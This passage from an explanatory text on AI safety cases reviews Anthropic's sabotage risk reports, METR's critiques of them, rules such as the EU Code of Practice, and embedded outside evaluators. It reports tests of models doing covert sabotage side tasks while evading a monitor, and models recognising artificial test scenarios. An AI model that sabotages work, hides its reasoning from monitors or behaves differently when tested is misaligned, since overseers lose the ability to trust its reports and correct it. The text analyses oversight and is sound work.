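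The company's estimate has the same weakness. The register's assumption about the agent is already at its maximum, but if any of the other five assumptions is wrong, the risk could be over 1 per cent. If the company is 90 per cent confident in each of the five, and they are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 59 per cent.

Changing the plan so that fewer assumptions matter may be easier than gathering more evidence for each one. Suppose the company gives the agent a copy of the code with no connection to its working systems, and this lowers the chance of serious damage to 5 per cent. The estimated risk falls to 0.1 per cent. Any one of the other four assumptions could then be wrong by the amount shown in the register without taking the risk over the limit. The company would mainly have to check that the copy has no connection, which is far less work than defending all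 five assumptions.

### Stating confidence in the argument

An estimate of the risk is different from confidence in the argument that produced it. The 0.9 per cent assumes that the argument is right. Suppose the company puts the chance of that at 59 per cent, and thinks that the risk would average about 3 per cent if something in the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then

(0.59 × 0.9%) + (0.41 × 3%) ≈ 1.8%

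or twice the original estimate.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* looks at how to express this second kind of uncertainty. Developers often present the main claim of a safety case, such as that releasing a system poses no unacceptable risk, as either true or false, but the evidence rarely justifies that much certainty. The paper works through an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. It finds that confidence is hard to quantify, although trying to do so can improve the safety case. It also proposes a way to decide which defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, to investigate first.

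To make the estimates easier to repeat, the paper suggests using several language models as an expert panel that gives estimates and then revises them. This makes the process more transparent but not necessarily more accurate, because the models may share blind spots. A company also shouldn't include the model it is assessing.

A safety case can also fail because it leaves out part of the system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York, 2025) addresses this problem. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument considers safety together with other ethical issues, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one connects the technical evidence to social and ethical questions, so that a reader can trace who is accountable for what. A grounded one follows established safety practice, which includes considering where people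 will use the system and matching effort to the risk.

In this approach, the safety case covers the whole system, and the AI model is only one part of it. The company's register fits this approach fairly well, because five of its six assumptions concern the environment, the staff and the possible damage. But the register doesn't cover who would suffer the damage or whether they have agreed to a 1 per cent risk, and a BIG argument would have to cover both.

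A safety argument that covers staff and settings as well as the model states more assumptions, so it may look less convincing than one about the model alone. The narrower argument depends on the same staff and settings without mentioning them, so a manager shouldn't prefer it just because it states fewer assumptions.

### Anthropic's pilot report

In its risk reports, Anthropic writes down its argument and lets outsiders criticise it. Anthropic (2025) called its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 a pilot, because the model was below the level at which company policy would have relied on such a report. No decision depended on the outcome, so the pilot doesn't show how the process would work when an unfavourable review would delay a product.

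The argument relied on the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security measures that Anthropic described as incomplete. Anthropic warned that substantially weakening any of these could substantially increase the risk. It didn't give a probability, because its staff didn't think they understood the routes to harm well enough to agree on one.

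In one test, Opus 4 had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When it could reason at length, it couldn't avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model couldn't reliably hide what it was doing, but said that better elicitation might noticeably improve its performance.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. The table shows METR's views on some of the assumptions behind that conclusion.

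| Assumption | Side | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks | AI system | Agreed |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | AI system | Mostly agreed, but doubted that this covers simple reasoning, such as recognising a test |
| It is unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals | AI system | Mostly agreed, but thought that awareness of being tested might have affected the evidence more than Anthropic claimed |
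| Monitoring would reveal attempts at sabotage | Developer | Thought the claim might be overconfident, and recommended testing the monitors on known cases |
| Sabotaging safety research or training data would be a complex task | Both | Anthropic had not explained how it judged this |

Assumptions about the developer and the AI system belong in one argument, and the difficulty of sabotage shows why. METR pointed out that this difficulty probably depends on the developer's precautions, and that current systems might be capable of sabotage if there were none. The claim that a model isn't capable of sabotage can therefore rest partly on an assumption about the developer.

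METR's most useful finding about Anthropic came from a follow-up question. Anthropic first answered, in a checklist from METR, that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

The review also changed the report in less dramatic ways. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues, although METR had also added some new ones. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers, because the reliability of a statement that the company found nothing worrying depends on how well it searched.

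### The reports of 2026

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says that Anthropic's policy now provides for a broad risk report every three to six months. The company has said it will work towards having outsiders review these reports publicly, which is weaker than promising a review each time.

A second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, followed in February 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with the argument than it had been in 2025. Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment, and METR marked its view of this claim as "uncertain". It thought the model could probably recognise many of the assessment's artificial scenarios, and it knew of some bad behaviour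 that the assessment had missed.

The review also contained evidence about how carefully Anthropic worked. The company had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, but the scan failed to run on 4 per cent of them, so staff did a basic manual check of those. METR recommended expanding one kind of monitoring from 10 per cent of the model's coding sessions to nearly all of them.

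Anthropic told METR privately that its tests of covert sabotage had some methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable than the report said. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. An analyst who corrected only the capability score would have missed what the problems suggested about those other experiments.

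Another objection concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which was Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three employees answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But METR (2026) pointed out that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

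METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified further problems with the survey. The most reassuring answer available was that replacement was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the survey would not have distinguished a 1 per cent chance from a 49 per cent chance. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent. The follow-up also fails the balance check on standards of evidence, because Anthropic questioned only the worrying answers.

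METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own testing and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. In its review of the sabotage report, METR had also taken some reassurance from several weeks of public use without a major incident.

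This kind of evidence doesn't exist when a company decides whether to start using a model internally. It can also look stronger than it is. When METR was reassured by the lack of incidents, neither company knew about the January test incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's statement was still accurate, because it referred only to public use.

Anthropic published another risk report in August. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, had the authority to request an external review but had not done so.

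A reviewer who only comments on a developer's report may also overlook a threat that the developer left out. METR did notice one omission in the Opus 4.6 report, which no longer stated the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR itself assessed the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator that does its own assessment can choose the threat model, though it still needs the companies' cooperation to get the facts.

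### A developer with a reason to mislead

METR has acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. For example, Anthropic looked into its first answer to the question about chain-of-thought training and corrected it. A company that wanted to mislead METR could have repeated the word "negligible", and METR might have had no way to find out.

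METR tried to check the answers independently by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system and let METR contact other staff privately. By the time it published the review, METR had been able to interview only one person, who gave no sign of a substantial inconsistency with the answers.

A single interview is a weak check, but the reviewer's freedom to choose whom to interview matters more than the number of interviews. Suppose a company has given a false answer, and one in five of the relevant employees knows this and would say so. One interview with a randomly chosen employee has a 20 per cent chance of revealing the problem, and ten have about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the company chooses the ten and leaves out everyone who knows, the chance is zero.

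If a developer can veto the publication of reviews, it could block unfavourable ones, and readers who see only the favourable ones may trust the company more than they should. Anthropic had the right to veto both of METR's 2026 reviews but didn't use it. It reduced the problem by allowing METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have asked about it if it never appeared.

When a developer has strong reasons to mislead, an analyst should give it credit only for evidence it could not have shaped. A reviewer can accept the value for the agent in the company's register because it is already the maximum. But the company produced the error rate and the drill results itself, and a reviewer who rejected both would return to a risk estimate of about 16 per cent. The company can close most of the gap between that figure and its own estimate by letting the reviewer choose the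 sample and run the drills.

### What rules ask for

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has provisions for both sides. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models.

On the AI side, signatories agree to elicit a model's abilities well enough to limit the risk of underestimating them, including the risk that the model deceives its testers. For misuse risks, the effort should match what misusers could realistically achieve. A test with a five-hour limit would be hard to defend under this provision if attackers could run the model for a day.

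Developers that sign the Code state which threat actors their security measures should withstand, including outsiders and insiders. This resembles a design-basis threat, except that each developer writes its own. The Code's provisions on insider threats also cover theft or sabotage by the model. Companies are expected to define who is responsible for managing the risks, but the Code doesn't specify what error rate they should assume for their own staff.

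A company can write one document to meet several sets of rules, as OpenAI did with its governance framework for the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. Because California's law and New York's RAISE Act set no minimum standard for a company's plans, a company can comply by following a weak plan. Audits of the kind in Illinois's SB 315 can show whether a company follows its plan, but they are less useful for finding safeguards the company never thought of, unless the auditor may also criticise the plan.

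OpenAI has also begun to apply safety cases to training, which it discussed in a September 2026 post. The model is still changing during training, so an assumption about its abilities could be out of date within days. A register of assumptions for a training run would therefore need review triggers tied to the run itself, such as a jump in a test score.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The incidents in the summer of 2026 led to pledges of much closer access for outside evaluators. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of them continuing access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him as saying that the evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's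 chief executive, promised to do the same.

By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both started, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported the details. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, has published some of the most detailed terms.

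| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Levels of risk, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| Talking to employees | Staff may share almost anything except user data, legal material and details of model architecture | OpenAI approves employees in advance, and Apollo has to involve it before substantive talks with anyone else |
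| Publication | No veto, and redactions only in agreed categories | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's other agreements are narrower. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

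Critics focused on access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

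The missing access affects assumptions about the developer more than assumptions about the AI system. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, mostly about the AI system: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. In the Hugging Face incident, staff had seen warnings and let the tests continue. An evaluator would be more likely to find that kind of failure in staff messages and conversations than in training data.

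Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This rule keeps Apollo from reporting rumours as findings, but it gives OpenAI considerable influence over evidence about its own conduct.

Employees also have to feel safe enough to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. One of those dismissed said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an evaluator can't treat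 silence from frightened employees as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Anthropic's arrangement has better terms on paper, but critics doubt that its evaluators are independent. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR has disclosed. Amodei's comparison was to a bank supervisor, which has legal powers that METR lacks. These are strong objections to relying on METR to stop Anthropic from doing something, but weaker objections to using METR's findings as evidence, since METR has published criticism of Anthropic's reports.

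Money raises a similar concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, but that it directly pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and already has a joint business group with it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the team doing the evaluation may still want to keep Anthropic.

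All these arrangements are voluntary, as is the White House accord in which the companies agreed to use outside auditors or evaluators. Courts may obtain evidence that the companies would not have offered. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that claim, and a lawsuit usually comes too late to affect the decision that caused the harm.

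The company in the running example can easily offer a reviewer better access than OpenAI has offered. The reviewer should be able to choose which past settings to recheck, start a drill without warning the staff on duty, and talk to the engineers without a manager present. The reviewer should also be able to tell the company's board which assumptions in the register they could not check, and why.
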